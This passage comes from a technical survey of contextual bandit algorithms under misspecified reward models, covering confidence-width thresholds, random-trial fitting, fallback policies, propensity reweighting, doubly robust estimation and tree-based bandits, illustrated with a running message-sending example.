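Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, reaches this bound by discarding most of its data. It updates the regression only in rounds where the chosen arm's confidence width exceeds a cut-off $\Gamma$ of order $\Delta/\sqrt d$. Each such observation narrows the widths, so the algorithm keeps only about $d/\Gamma^2$ of them. To allow for misspecification, a confidence interval from a regression on $n$ observations must include an extra $\epsilon\sqrt n$ times the width, a multiplier that would grow without limit if the algorithm kept all its data. With at most about $d/\Gamma^2$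 observations, the extra amount at a width of $\Gamma$ is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt d$, which is below $\Delta$. The algorithm's loss in the rounds it discards is therefore smaller than $\Delta$, the smallest possible positive loss, so it must be zero. DS-OFUL requires $\Delta$ as an input, but Zhang, He and colleagues prove that SupLinUCB, an older algorithm that eliminates arms in stages, achieves a similar bound without it.

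The threshold is hard to meet because one near-tie determines $\Delta$ for the whole problem. In the running example, the two arms tie at $x=0.25$, and the gaps nearby are arbitrarily small. Even if the only contexts were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the smallest gap would be 0.1. With four coefficients, the threshold would then be 0.05, a tenth of the actual error.

A large error in a clearly inferior arm shouldn't matter much, and *gap-adjusted misspecification* makes this idea precise. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, introduced it for bandits without contexts. Let $r(x)$ be the loss from choosing arm $x$ instead of the best arm $x^*$. They require a linear function $f$ with

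$$|f(x)-f^*(x)|\le\rho\,r(x)\quad\text{for every arm }x,\qquad 0\le\rho<1.$$

The model must be exactly right for the best arm and may be further off the worse an arm is. Since $f(x^*)=f^*(x^*)$, the true loss satisfies $r(x)\le f(x^*)-f(x)+\rho\,r(x)$, and therefore

$$r(x)\le\frac{f(x^*)-f(x)}{1-\rho}.$$

The true loss is therefore at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times the loss implied by the linear model. LinUCB keeps the sum of the implied losses to order $\sqrt T$, so the total regret is also of order $\sqrt T$.

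For LinUCB, the proof needs $\rho$ to be below a limit of order $1/(d\sqrt{\log T})$. Liu, Yin and Wang point out that $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ is still about 0.19 after a trillion rounds, and conclude that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of misspecification in practice. But their condition also divides this number by $8d$, which lowers the tolerated level to roughly 0.02 even with a single feature. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) removes the dependence on $T$. It uses a version of Lattimore and colleagues' elimination algorithm, which works in batches and drops arms that are clearly worse, and needs only a $\rho$ of order $1/\sqrt d$. The natural extension to contexts would not cover the running example, because the line for A would have to be exact on both the coldest and the hottest days.

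Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, drop any limit on the size of the error and ask whether the fitted model ranks the best arm first regardless of the data used to fit it. Suppose two arms pay 20 and 3, and each has a single feature, equal to 3 for the first arm and 1 for the second. Fitting to the first arm alone gives $\theta=20/3\approx6.7$, fitting to the second gives $\theta=3$, and fitting to data from both gives a value in between. All these values are positive, so the model always predicts a higher reward for the first arm, and even a greedy algorithm plays it forever.

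If the second arm's reward is 18 instead, the mixtures range from 6.7 to 18 and the ranking is again always right. The worst-case error of the best linear model is 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2, so a condition that compares error with gap would not cover this problem.

Problems with this property form the *robust region*. To check whether a problem with $d$ features belongs to it, one fits the model exactly to the rewards of each set of $d$ arms with linearly independent features and checks that each fit ranks the best arm first. These exact fits are enough because every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of them. In the robust region, LinUCB and epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate of $1/\sqrt t$ have regret of order $\sqrt T$ without modification. Banerjee and Gopalan prove similar results for contextual problems.

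The running example fails this kind of check. A line through A's rewards at any two contexts below 0.5 predicts $-1$ at $x=1$, so A ranks below B there. If A's reward were 1.6 higher at every temperature, the line would have the same error, but any line through two of A's rewards would stay at or above 0.6 on the whole range. The app would then correctly send message A to everyone, whatever data it started with. The check requires the true rewards, so an analyst can use it to explain why a wrong model did no harm, but not to predict that a model will be harmless.

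### Fitting the model to random trials

*Agnostic* algorithms assume nothing about the rewards and search a class of policies directly, so they don't depend on a correct reward model. However, their guarantees compare the algorithm only with the best policy in that class. In the running example, the best policy that two lines can induce still loses 0.0625 per round against the optimal policy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that any algorithm restricted to a class of models or policies will incur some linear regret if the restriction is wrong, and they aim to quantify it.

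Their algorithm, Epsilon-FALCON, splits each of FALCON's epochs into two phases and changes how the model is fitted:

1. In the passive phase, a fraction $q$ of the epoch, the algorithm chooses arms uniformly at random.
2. In the active phase, it chooses arms with FALCON's sampling rule.
3. After the epoch, it finds the smallest sum of squared errors that any model in the class achieves on the passive data. It keeps every model whose sum exceeds this minimum by no more than a small margin.
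4. Among the models it has kept, it chooses the one that best fits the active data and uses it in the next epoch.

With high probability, the kept set always contains the best linear approximation under random assignment. The set shrinks as passive data accumulate, so the fitted model must converge to that approximation. The skewed data from the active phase can affect only which model is chosen from the set, which is determined by the random trials.

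Let $b$ be the mean squared error of the best linear approximation, averaged over contexts and arms. Up to constants, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{KTd\,\ln\frac{\ln T}{\delta}}+KT\sqrt{\frac{b}{\sqrt q}}+qT,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The last term is the cost of random trials, and the middle term is the cost of misspecification, which more random trials reduce. An analyst who knew $b$ could balance the two with $q$ proportional to $K^{4/5}b^{2/5}$. For two arms and a $b$ of 0.0001, the price is then about 0.044 per round, ignoring constants.

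Epsilon-FALCON recovers an arm that earlier data left untried in some region, because the passive phase plays every arm in every context. In the variant of the running example where A's reward on the right half rises to 2 at $x=1$, the greedy algorithm earns only 0.5625 per round. Under random assignment, the best-fitting line for A's reward is $0.25+x$, which is above B's reward when $x>0.25$. The active phase would therefore settle on playing A when $x>0.25$ and earn 0.6875 per round, which is more than the greedy algorithm earns but less than the 0.78 that a policy based on two lines could earn.

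In the original example, random trials fill the gaps in the data but may not improve the policy. The best-fitting lines for A and B both equal 0.5, so noise determines where the app sends each message. A policy with a single cut-off can earn a reward anywhere from 0.4375 to 0.5625. The greedy algorithm earns 0.5625, so an algorithm with better data could do worse than the greedy one.

### Returning to an earlier policy

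Krishnamurthy and colleagues took a different approach in 2021 with Safe-FALCON, which fits its model in the usual way and watches the rewards. It proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with uniformly random choices, since its first model predicts the same reward for every arm, and then runs like FALCON+.
2. After each epoch, it calculates a lower bound on the expected reward of the policy it has just used, by subtracting a margin for chance from the average observed reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the margin after an epoch of 1,000 rounds is about 0.06.
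3. It remembers the policy with the highest lower bound so far. The optimal policy must earn at least that much.
4. At intervals during the next epoch, it checks whether its total reward has fallen below what FALCON's theory would allow if the model were correct.
5. If the total is too low, it stops updating and plays the remembered policy for good.

The algorithm doesn't need the size of the misspecification as an input. While FALCON's exploration is large relative to $\sqrt B$, regret falls as fast as it would with a correct model. Around the time the two become comparable, the policy loses order $\sqrt{KB}$ per round, and the lower bound on its reward is high enough for the algorithm to keep it or a better one. Misspecification therefore adds at most order $\sqrt{KB}\,T$ to the regret. This improves on Epsilon-FALCON's guarantee, which the 2021 paper gives as order $K^{2/5}\epsilon^{4/5}T$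 for a similar average error $\epsilon$. With two arms and an error of 0.01, the two terms are about 0.014 and 0.033 per round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also construct a problem in which every policy that depends on the context through a model in the class loses at least order $\sqrt{KB}$ per round.

A version of Safe-FALCON that also tests each epoch's average reward detected the misspecification on the step function that made FALCON+ swing back and forth. It did so some time after epoch 12, or roughly 8,000 rounds. In each of the 50 runs it then kept one policy with constant regret, and the average regret stopped rising. The test was slow, since FALCON+ had already begun to make many mistakes in epoch 9, but it has to be slow to avoid mistaking ordinary noise for misspecification.

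Safe-FALCON limits the loss from a misspecified reward model but doesn't recover a neglected arm. Its test compares the algorithm's current reward with its past reward, so it would never trigger on the greedy algorithm in the running example, which earns a steady 0.5625. The guarantee relies on the early epochs, when Safe-FALCON still plays every arm often in every context. Once the test triggers, Safe-FALCON switches to a fixed policy and stops learning, even though that policy may still choose some arms at random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest algorithms that continue to experiment after the switch for future work.

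### Several guesses about the error

Foster and colleagues handle an unknown error by running about $\ln T$ versions of an algorithm, or 13 for a million rounds. The versions are designed for errors of $e^{-1}$, $e^{-2}$, $e^{-3}$ and so on, and those designed for larger errors explore more. In every round, a *master* algorithm decides which version chooses the arm. The master is itself a bandit algorithm whose arms are the versions.

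Combining algorithms like this usually has a hidden cost. A version that the master rarely selects gets little data and learns slowly, so it may look worse than it would be if it ran alone. To compensate, each version weights its observations by the inverse of the probability with which the master selected it, and the master's design cancels the extra regret from these weights. The cancellation works here because the weights affect only the cost of learning and not the term for misspecification. The master can therefore be tuned without knowing the error. The combined regret is of order

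$$d\sqrt T\,\log T+\epsilon_{\mathrm{avg}}\sqrt d\,T,$$

which is as good as if the algorithm had known the error in advance, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof doesn't require contexts to come from a fixed distribution, but it does require a regression method with guarantees for data that arrive in any order.

The combination can recover a neglected arm because the versions that assume large errors never stop exploring. With two arms, the version that assumes an error of $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ has a sampling rule close to FALCON's, with the parameter $\gamma$ capped at about 10.4. If it started from the line that puts A 1.5 below B at $x=1$, it would still play A in nearly 6% of those contexts. The versions have separate regressions, so what this one learned about A would not correct the others. For the combination to benefit, the master would have to detect that this version earns more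 reward and select it more often.

Later research extended these methods to larger sets of arms and to contexts that depend on each other. *Taming the Monster Every Context* generalises FALCON to very large sets of arms. Its algorithm, OE2D, chooses propensities that balance predicted reward against *coverage*, a measure of how well trials under those propensities would reveal the value of other choices. OE2D refits the model only about $\log T$ times. Its main results assume realizability, but the analysis extends to misspecified models, corrupted rewards and shifts in the distribution of contexts. OE2D calculates coverage separately in each context, so trials of the indoor message on cold days would not count as evidence about hot days.

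Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, use an algorithm that tolerates misspecification on a problem where the reward model is correct. In their setting, the arms available in one round depend on those available in the round before. They replace each possible coefficient vector with a single artificial arm, the average of the arms that a greedy algorithm with those coefficients would choose. Their algorithm estimates these averages from data and treats the estimation error as misspecification. It runs Lattimore and colleagues' elimination algorithm in phases, assuming a smaller error in each. If the error falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the regret it adds grows only as $\sqrt T$, so total regret remains sublinear. By contrast, the error of a line fitted to a V-shaped reward does not fall with more data.

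## Does reweighting the observations repair the model?

If an algorithm randomises its choices, the probability that it chose each arm is available and can be used to correct for the way its policy skews that arm's data. *Inverse propensity weighting* weights each observation by one over its propensity, the probability of choosing the arm that was chosen. If the app sends the indoor message on one hot day in ten, each of those days counts ten times in the regression, to account for the nine on which the app sent the other message.

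### How the weights cancel the policy

For arm $a$, the weighted regression minimises

$$\sum_{t:\,a_t=a}\frac{1}{p_t(a\mid x_t)}\,\big(r_t-x_t^\top\theta\big)^2,$$

where $p_t(a\mid x)$ is the arm's propensity in round $t$. Given the history, the algorithm plays arm $a$ at context $x$ with exactly this probability, so the round's expected contribution to the sum is

$$\mathbb E_x\!\left[p_t(a\mid x)\,\frac{1}{p_t(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb E\big[(r(a)-x^\top\theta)^2\mid x\big]\right]=\mathbb E\big[(r(a)-x^\top\theta)^2\big],$$

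where $r(a)$ is the reward that arm $a$ would give. The right-hand side is the error the line would have if the algorithm played the arm in every arriving context. Its minimiser is the best linear approximation, whatever policies the algorithm has followed. Guo and Xu use this argument to prove that weighted estimates converge to the best linear approximation even if the model is wrong. They require positive propensities that do not shrink too fast. If an arm's propensities fall as $t^{-1/2}$, for example, the estimation error shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$ instead of the usual $T^{-1/2}$.

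Weighting fixes the step-function example, in which arm 1 has a reward of 1 above $x=0.5$ and 0 below, and arm 2 always has a reward of 0.5. If arm 1 has a propensity of 1% in the left half and 99% in the right, the unweighted line predicts a higher reward for arm 1 than for arm 2 at every $x$. The weighted line approaches $-0.25+1.5x$, as it would under random assignment, and no longer depends on the policy.

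Reweighting increases variance because each observation from the left half has a weight of 100, so a few noisy rewards can tilt the whole line. A common remedy is *clipping*, which replaces the weight with $1/\max(\gamma,p)$ for some threshold $\gamma$. The table shows where arm 1's line crosses 0.5 with unlimited data. The last column gives the effective number of observations after 10,000 rounds, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which roughly measures how many equally weighted observations would be as informative.

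| Weights for arm 1 | Line crosses 0.5 at | Loss per round | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nowhere (always above) | 0.25 | 5,000 |
| Clipped at $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.29 | 0.10 | 3,010 |
| Clipped at $\gamma=0.05$ | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1,440 |
| Not clipped | 0.50 | 0 | 198 |

Clipping brings back part of the bias, and more data do not remove it. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) proposes shrinking the weights to minimise a bound on the mean squared error of an estimated policy value. That is a sensible goal for evaluating a policy, but a bandit algorithm is also affected by whatever cut-off the shrunken weights produce.

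### Where there is nothing to weight

The cancellation fails wherever the propensity is zero, because no observations from those contexts can enter the sum. In the running example, the greedy algorithm plays A with probability one below $x=0.25$ and never above it. All of A's weights are therefore 1, and weighted regression gives the same fit as ordinary regression. Apart from noise, A's rewards on $[0,0.5]$ lie on the line $1-2x$, so regression with any other weights would also fit that line and predict $-1$ at $x=1$.

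The weights can be used to detect contexts missing from an arm's data, which the residuals could not. If every context has a positive propensity, the sum of an arm's weights divided by the number of rounds should be close to 1. For A under the greedy policy it is 0.25, so three quarters of the arriving contexts have no counterpart in A's data.

Thompson sampling's propensities are never zero, but they can be too small for reweighting to help. After 100 rounds, A's propensity at $x=1$ is below about 3 in a billion, so an observation of A there would have a weight of over 300 million. The weighted sum is still correct on average, but only because this almost impossible observation would change it enormously. In practically every run, the estimate is as wrong as it is without weights.

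Reweighting helps more once the algorithm has tried the arm a few times in the neglected region. After 1,000 observations of A on $[0,0.25]$, an unweighted regression needs 21 trials at $x=1$ before its prediction there rises above B's reward. If each of those trials has a clipped weight of 10, three are enough. Reweighting can speed up the correction of an error, but something else must make the algorithm try the arm.

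### Balanced Thompson sampling

Dimakopoulou, Zhou, Athey and Imbens built the weights into linear Thompson sampling (LinTS) and LinUCB. Their balanced version of Thompson sampling works as follows:

1. Until every arm has a fitted model, choose arms uniformly at random.
2. In each later round, draw coefficients $\tilde\theta_a\sim\mathcal N(\hat\theta_a,\alpha^2\hat V_a)$ for every arm and play the arm with the highest $x_t^\top\tilde\theta_a$.
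3. Observe the reward and add the observation to that arm's history.
4. Estimate the propensity of each past observation by simulation. Each iteration picks an earlier round at random, draws a reward for every arm from the posterior of that time, and records which arm wins. The propensity is the share of iterations that the observed arm wins.
5. Give each observation the weight $1/\max(\gamma,p)$ and put the arm's weights on the diagonal of a matrix $W_a$.
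6. Refit the arm by weighted ridge regression:

$$B_a=X_a^\top W_aX_a+\lambda I,\qquad \hat\theta_a=B_a^{-1}X_a^\top W_a\mathbf r_a.$$

The covariance $\hat V_a$ is $B_a^{-1}$ times an estimate of the noise variance. The published pseudocode estimates that variance by the weighted sum of squared residuals, without dividing by the number of observations. Taken literally, this would keep the draws from narrowing as data accumulate, so the missing division is probably a mistake.

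Step 4 averages the propensity over past rounds instead of using its value when the algorithm made the choice. An observation from a round when the arm was unlikely to be chosen then gets a less extreme weight if the arm was a likely choice in other rounds. Balanced LinUCB needs such an average because LinUCB's propensities in any single round are zero or one. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the chosen arm from the context, and uses the predicted probabilities as propensities. Dimakopoulou and colleagues also apply the weights to forests, and they mention weights that directly match the average context of an arm's data to that of all arriving cases. No such weights exist for A under the greedy policy, because its observed contexts are all below 0.25 and their weighted average cannot reach the overall average of 0.5.

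The regret bounds for both balanced algorithms assume that the true rewards are linear, so they give no guarantee when the reward model is misspecified, which is when the weights are most needed. The bound for balanced LinUCB is of order $\sqrt{TdK}$, roughly the same as for ordinary LinUCB. Most later theory also assumes linear rewards. *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Thompson Sampling* (2025) reviews weighted and related estimators that treat the rewards of unchosen arms as missing data, and notes that many of their guarantees need independent or sufficiently varied contexts. Its own estimator achieves regret of order $d\sqrt T$ without that requirement, but the bound is still for linear bandits.

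### Three arms and an unlucky start

The evidence on misspecification comes from a simulation. Contexts have two independent standard normal coordinates, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the three arms have expected rewards

$$f^*(x,0)=\tfrac12(x_0+1)^2+\tfrac12(x_1+1)^2,\qquad f^*(x,1)=1,\qquad f^*(x,2)=2-f^*(x,0),$$

with a noise variance of 0.01. Arm 2 is best inside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ around the point $(-1,-1)$, and arm 0 is best outside it, which covers about 65% of contexts. Arm 1 is never better than both.

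The first 50 contexts, however, all have both coordinates between $-1.15$ and $-0.85$, and the algorithm assigns them to arms at random. Rewards there are almost constant, at about 0 for arm 0, 1 for arm 1 and 2 for arm 2, so the first fitted models rank arm 2 highest and arm 0 lowest everywhere. The algorithm easily corrects its overestimate of arm 2, because it plays that arm and observes lower rewards than predicted. But the model then still ranks arm 1 above arm 0, so the underestimate of arm 0 can persist.

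Each algorithm ran for 10,000 rounds with two models, one that included squared terms and was correct, and one with linear terms only. *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* reports the share of runs that found the optimal assignment in that time:

| Algorithm | Correct model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| LinTS | 84% | 39% |
| Balanced LinTS | 92% | 58% |
| LinUCB | 51% | 29% |
| Balanced LinUCB | 79% | 30% |

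The left column shows that even a correct model can fail after an unrepresentative start. LinUCB failed in about half its runs because its estimated uncertainty about arm 0 was too low to make it try the arm early. In one run illustrated in the paper, LinUCB needed 240 observations to find the right assignment. Balanced LinUCB needed 110 because it gave more weight to the few trials of arm 0 outside the initial square. With the linear model, the weights helped Thompson sampling considerably and LinUCB hardly at all. Thompson sampling's random draws spread a few trials of arm 0 over many contexts, whereas LinUCB assigns whole regions to a single arm.

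The paper calls the target in the right column the "(constrained) optimal" assignment because no linear model can represent a circular boundary. The best linear approximations are $2+x_0+x_1$ for arm 0, 1 for arm 1 and $-x_0-x_1$ for arm 2. Under these approximations, arm 0 is best when $x_0+x_1>-1$ and arm 2 is best otherwise. A short calculation gives this policy an average reward of about 2.18 per round, against 2.36 for the truly optimal policy. An algorithm that reaches the constrained target therefore still has linear regret, of about 0.18 per round. Moving the boundary to $x_0+x_1=-0.59$ would reduce the loss to about 0.15, but least squares minimises squared prediction error, not this loss.

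The comparison also slightly favours the balanced algorithms. All four algorithms had an exploration constant tuned over three values, but the balanced ones also had a clipping threshold tuned over four values, which gave them more chances to do well.

### Evidence from classification data

The same researchers compared the algorithms on 300 public classification datasets, again treating the labels as arms. Balanced LinTS and balanced LinUCB did better overall than their ordinary versions. Ordinary LinTS still beat balanced LinUCB, so random assignment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Balanced LinTS also outperformed an agnostic algorithm.

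These results show that weighting can help on ordinary data, but they give little evidence about permanent errors. Of the 300 datasets, 210 have at most 1,000 observations, so the comparison mostly measures early learning. None of the datasets starts with a sample confined to part of the covariate space, and nobody knows how far each one departs from linearity.

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) ran a larger comparison of three ways of learning from randomised choices, using more than 500 datasets. One was a regression with inverse propensity weights. The other two, simple propensity weighting and the *doubly robust* method, first estimate every arm's reward and then train a classifier on the estimates. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the weighted regression had 133 more statistically significant wins than losses against simple propensity weighting, and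 155 more against the doubly robust method. Part of the advantage may come from the regression being easier to solve than the classification problem.

The study by Bietti and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the weights, because it does not test an unweighted regression under the same exploration. It does show that weights are often unnecessary. A plain greedy algorithm, which uses no weights, came a close second overall and beat epsilon-greedy on a net 54 of the 330 held-out datasets, under the reward coding that generally worked best. On some datasets, though, both greedy and the confidence-based method that came first did much worse than a more cautious algorithm. Bietti and colleagues suggest that failed modelling assumptions may be the reason.

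### A better fit and a worse decision

Suppose the app in the running example tries both messages often enough at every temperature. The correctly weighted line for A is then flat at 0.5 and matches B's everywhere, as also happens under Epsilon-FALCON's random trials. Noise may tilt the lines, but a helpful tilt is as likely as a harmful one, so the app earns 0.5 per round on average. The greedy algorithm earns more, 0.5625, with its uncorrected line.

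By the usual measure of fit, the weighted line is far better. Over all contexts, the mean squared error of the line $1-2x$ is

$$\int_{0.5}^{1}\big[(1-2x)-(2x-1)\big]^2dx=\tfrac23,$$

while that of the flat line is $1/12$, an eighth as large. The policy, however, depends only on where A's line lies above B's. The line $1-2x$ is exact on the left half and puts the crossing at 0.25, where it belongs. Its huge errors on the right cost the app only the reward it could have earned above 0.75. The flat line spreads moderate errors over the whole range and gets no crossing right.

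The result is similar in Guo and Xu's example with the contexts $-4$ and $1$, where LinUCB settles on one of two policies that both earn about 0.29 per round. If the algorithm used correctly weighted estimates, the slopes would approach $-0.088$ for the good arm and $-0.015$ for the poor one. It would then settle on the same policy in every run, choosing the good arm at $x=-4$ and the poor arm at $x=1$. That policy also earns 0.29, so weighting would not increase the reward.

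An alternative is to use the weights to estimate a policy's value directly, instead of estimating the rewards. With randomised data, the weighted average reward of "play A below 0.25" converges to 0.5625, so a search over policies with a single cut-off would find that policy or its mirror image. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm of this kind that updates its policy every round. The algorithm caps the ratio of a candidate policy's propensity to the propensity it used, and raises the cap slowly, to about 11 after 10,000 rounds in the most favourable case. It also penalises candidates whose estimated value has a high variance. Under certain conditions, which do not include a correct reward model, its regret relative to the best policy in the class grows only as $\log^2 T$.

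One condition is that a policy's choices must approach the best policy's choices as its value approaches the best value. The running example violates this if the class contains both "A below 0.25" and "A above 0.75", or softened versions of them, because the two have equal values but opposite choices. The variance penalty also makes the algorithm conservative where it has little data, so it would be slow to try A on hot days.

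Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a reward model. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to contextual bandits. For arm $a$ in round $t$, the estimated reward is

$$\hat f(x_t,a)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{p_t(a\mid x_t)}\big(r_t-\hat f(x_t,a)\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}$ is 1 if the algorithm played arm $a$ and 0 otherwise. Rawat explains that its average is correct if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. A bandit algorithm that randomises knows its propensities, so a wrong reward model causes no bias.

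A bad model can still make the doubly robust estimate noisy. At $x=1$ in the running example, the model predicts $-1$ for A and the truth is 1. If the app chooses between the messages by coin toss, the estimate is $-1+2\times2=3$ when it plays A and $-1$ when it doesn't. The average is the true value, 1, but the standard deviation is 2. Simple propensity weighting gives 2 or 0, with half the standard deviation. A bad enough model thus makes the doubly robust estimate worse than using no model, which may be part of the reason doubly robust estimation lost to simple weighting by 63 datasets under epsilon-greedy in the comparison by Bietti and colleagues. If the app never plays A at $x=1$, the correction never applies, and the estimate is the model's $-1$.

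### Fitting the difference between arms

A reward model often has to describe patterns that don't affect the decision. Heat may reduce everyone's activity in a complicated way, whichever message the app sends. Carranza, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2022), in *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles*, therefore fit only the difference in reward between arms, so that a pattern common to all arms drops out. With two arms, let $p(x)$ be the propensity of A, $\tau(x)=f^*(x,A)-f^*(x,B)$ the difference, and $\mu(x)$ the average reward under the current policy. Then

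$$r_t-\mu(x_t)=\big(\mathbf 1\{a_t=A\}-p(x_t)\big)\,\tau(x_t)+\text{noise}.$$

Their method, the *R-learner*, estimates $\mu$ first and then fits $\tau$ by least squares. An inaccurate estimate of $\mu$ adds noise but no bias, as long as it comes from separate data. Apart from noise, the fit $\hat\tau$ minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\big[p(x)\,(1-p(x))\,(\hat\tau(x)-\tau(x))^2\big].$$

Contexts where the algorithm chooses one arm with probability near 1 get little weight, so the weights stay bounded. Under epsilon-greedy with two arms, $p(1-p)$ is the same in every context, whichever arm has the higher predicted reward. On the step function, the fitted difference would therefore approach $1.5x-0.75$ and give the optimal policy without inverse weights.

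Carranza and colleagues prove that, by their measure, a class of functions is never more misspecified for the difference in rewards between arms than for the rewards themselves. Their algorithm uses Safe-FALCON's test and has the same form of guarantee, with a linear term of order $\sqrt{KB}\,T$, but $B$ now measures the error in the difference. In simulations with 100 features and 10,000 rounds, they added a jump to the rewards of both arms that a linear model could not represent. The algorithm that fitted rewards did little better than random choice, and the one that fitted differences did noticeably better. When the difference was also nonlinear, both algorithms performed worse, although a penalty that favours simpler models restored much of the advantage of fitting differences.

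In the running example, taking the difference between the rewards does not cancel the V shape, because B's reward is constant. The difference is the same V, lowered by 0.5. With randomised data, the best-fitting line is zero everywhere, so A and B tie as before. With the greedy algorithm's data, $p(x)$ is always zero or one, so $\mathbf 1\{a_t=A\}-p(x_t)$ is zero in every round and all lines fit equally well. Separate regressions on the same data instead predict with great confidence that A is worse by 1.5 at $x=1$.

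## Do forests and other flexible models remove the false certainty?

An analyst who distrusts the straight line can replace it with a model that can fit almost any curve. With enough data from every temperature, such a model would learn arm A's V shape in the running example, and its policy would have both cut-offs. But at temperatures where the algorithm has never tried A, the model's design determines both the predicted reward and the stated uncertainty.

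### How a forest predicts

A *regression tree* sorts contexts into regions, called leaves, with a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the temperature above 20 degrees?". Its prediction for a context is the average reward of the observations in the same leaf. A *random forest* averages many trees, each grown on a random part of the data. If $L_n(x)$ is the set of observations that share a leaf with $x$ in tree $n$, a forest of $N$ trees predicts

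$$\hat f(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,r_i,\qquad w_i(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{\mathbf 1\{i\in L_n(x)\}}{|L_n(x)|}.$$

The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the forest cannot predict a reward outside the range it has observed. Apart from noise, it would never predict $-1$ for A.

A tree splits the data to separate high rewards from low ones, but some rewards are high only by luck. If the tree then averages the same rewards within each leaf, it exaggerates the differences between leaves. *Honest splitting* avoids this by using one part of the data to choose the splits and another to calculate the averages. Dimakopoulou and colleagues built a bandit on honest forests, one for each arm, because overfitting to a few outliers does the most harm early in learning.

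The usual variance estimate for such a forest compares trees grown on different subsamples. If leaving out some observations changes the prediction a lot, the estimated variance is high. The algorithm can use the prediction and its standard error in Thompson sampling or an upper confidence bound, as it would with a linear model.

Neither number reflects distance from the data. With a single feature, no tree can split beyond its last observation, so its outermost leaf extends to the end of the range. Every context beyond that observation gets the same prediction and the same standard error, whereas a fitted line's standard error at least grows with distance. The trees also tend to agree there, because their outermost leaves average nearly the same few rewards.

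### Two starting samples

In the running example, A's expected reward is $|2x-1|$ and B's is 0.5. Suppose for simplicity that every tree's outermost leaf holds the ten observations of A with the highest $x$, and that the algorithm starts with the correct value of B's expected reward.

Suppose the first 50 observations of A are spread evenly over $[0,0.25]$. The outermost leaf then covers 0.2 to 0.25, where A's reward averages 0.55, and the forest predicts 0.55 at every higher $x$. This average of ten noisy rewards has a standard error of about 0.03, so A's predicted reward is higher than B's about 94% of the time, in which case a greedy algorithm tries A on the next hot day. A line fitted to the same data predicts $-1$ at $x=1$, almost nine standard errors below B.

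The forest has not yet learned the V shape, though. Contexts between 0.25 and 0.75 arrive twice as often as those above 0.75, and in that middle range A's average reward is lower than B's. A single trial at $x=0.5$, with a reward of 0, pulls the average of the outermost leaf down to 0.49. A greedy algorithm would then stop trying A on hot days. If its first few trials fall above 0.75 instead, the average rises and the algorithm goes on to collect the data it needs. Thompson sampling depends less on this luck because the surprising reward also raises the variance within the leaf. The standard error doubles to about 0.06, and A still has the higher draw about 44% of the time.

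If the 50 observations are instead spread over $[0,0.5]$, the outermost leaf covers 0.4 to 0.5 and averages 0.1. The forest therefore predicts 0.1 at $x=1$, where the true value is 1. With a standard error of 0.037, its estimate for A is 11 standard errors below B. The line put A 20 standard errors below B, but the decision is the same. The greedy algorithm plays A only when $x$ is below 0.25 and loses 0.0625 per round, although the forest could represent the optimal policy.

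However, the forest's false certainty doesn't grow over time. New observations of A come from cold days and never enter the outermost leaf, so the leaf's standard error stays at 0.037, while the line's standard error at $x=1$ falls to 0.0076 after 100,000 rounds. Thompson sampling with a forest therefore has a constant probability of trying A on a hot day. This guarantees that it eventually tries A, but the probability is about 3 in $10^{28}$. Dimakopoulou and colleagues multiply the standard error in their upper confidence bound by a constant times $\sqrt{2\ln t}$. With a constant of 1, the bound for A would exceed 0.5 after about $10^{26}$ rounds.

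With noisier rewards, this local uncertainty leads to useful exploration. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the leaf's standard error would be about 0.32, and Thompson sampling would try A in about 10% of hot contexts until the new data corrected its estimates.

The second starting sample is closer to what a bandit algorithm tends to produce. An algorithm stops playing an arm in contexts where it starts to do worse than the alternative, so the arm's data often end where its reward is close to or below the alternative's. A forest predicts that same reward for every context beyond the data, so it misses an arm that becomes good again further out.

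### Tree-based bandits and how they measure uncertainty

*A Practical Method for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems Using Decision Trees* (Elmachtoub, McNellis and colleagues, 2017) presents TreeBootstrap, an algorithm that imitates Thompson sampling without a prior. In each round, it resamples each arm's observations with replacement, fits a tree to each resample and plays the arm with the highest predicted reward. Differences between resamples replace draws from a posterior.

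A resample can contain only rewards that the algorithm has already observed. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that the algorithm would therefore drop an arm whose first reward is a failure, because every later tree would predict a success rate of zero. They suggest offering each arm until it succeeds, or adding one invented success and one invented failure at the context of the arm's first observation. Either remedy keeps the algorithm from dropping the arm everywhere, but it can still drop the arm in some regions. If the indoor message failed on all of the warmest days on which the app tried it, trees with a leaf containing only those days would also predict zero for a heatwave, even if the message had succeeded on a cold morning.

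BanditForest, an earlier method by Féraud and co-authors, avoids the problem. According to Elmachtoub and colleagues, it chooses arms uniformly at random in a given context until it has fully learned all the trees that apply there, so it would try A on hot days. In their experiments, however, it spent most of the available rounds choosing at random.

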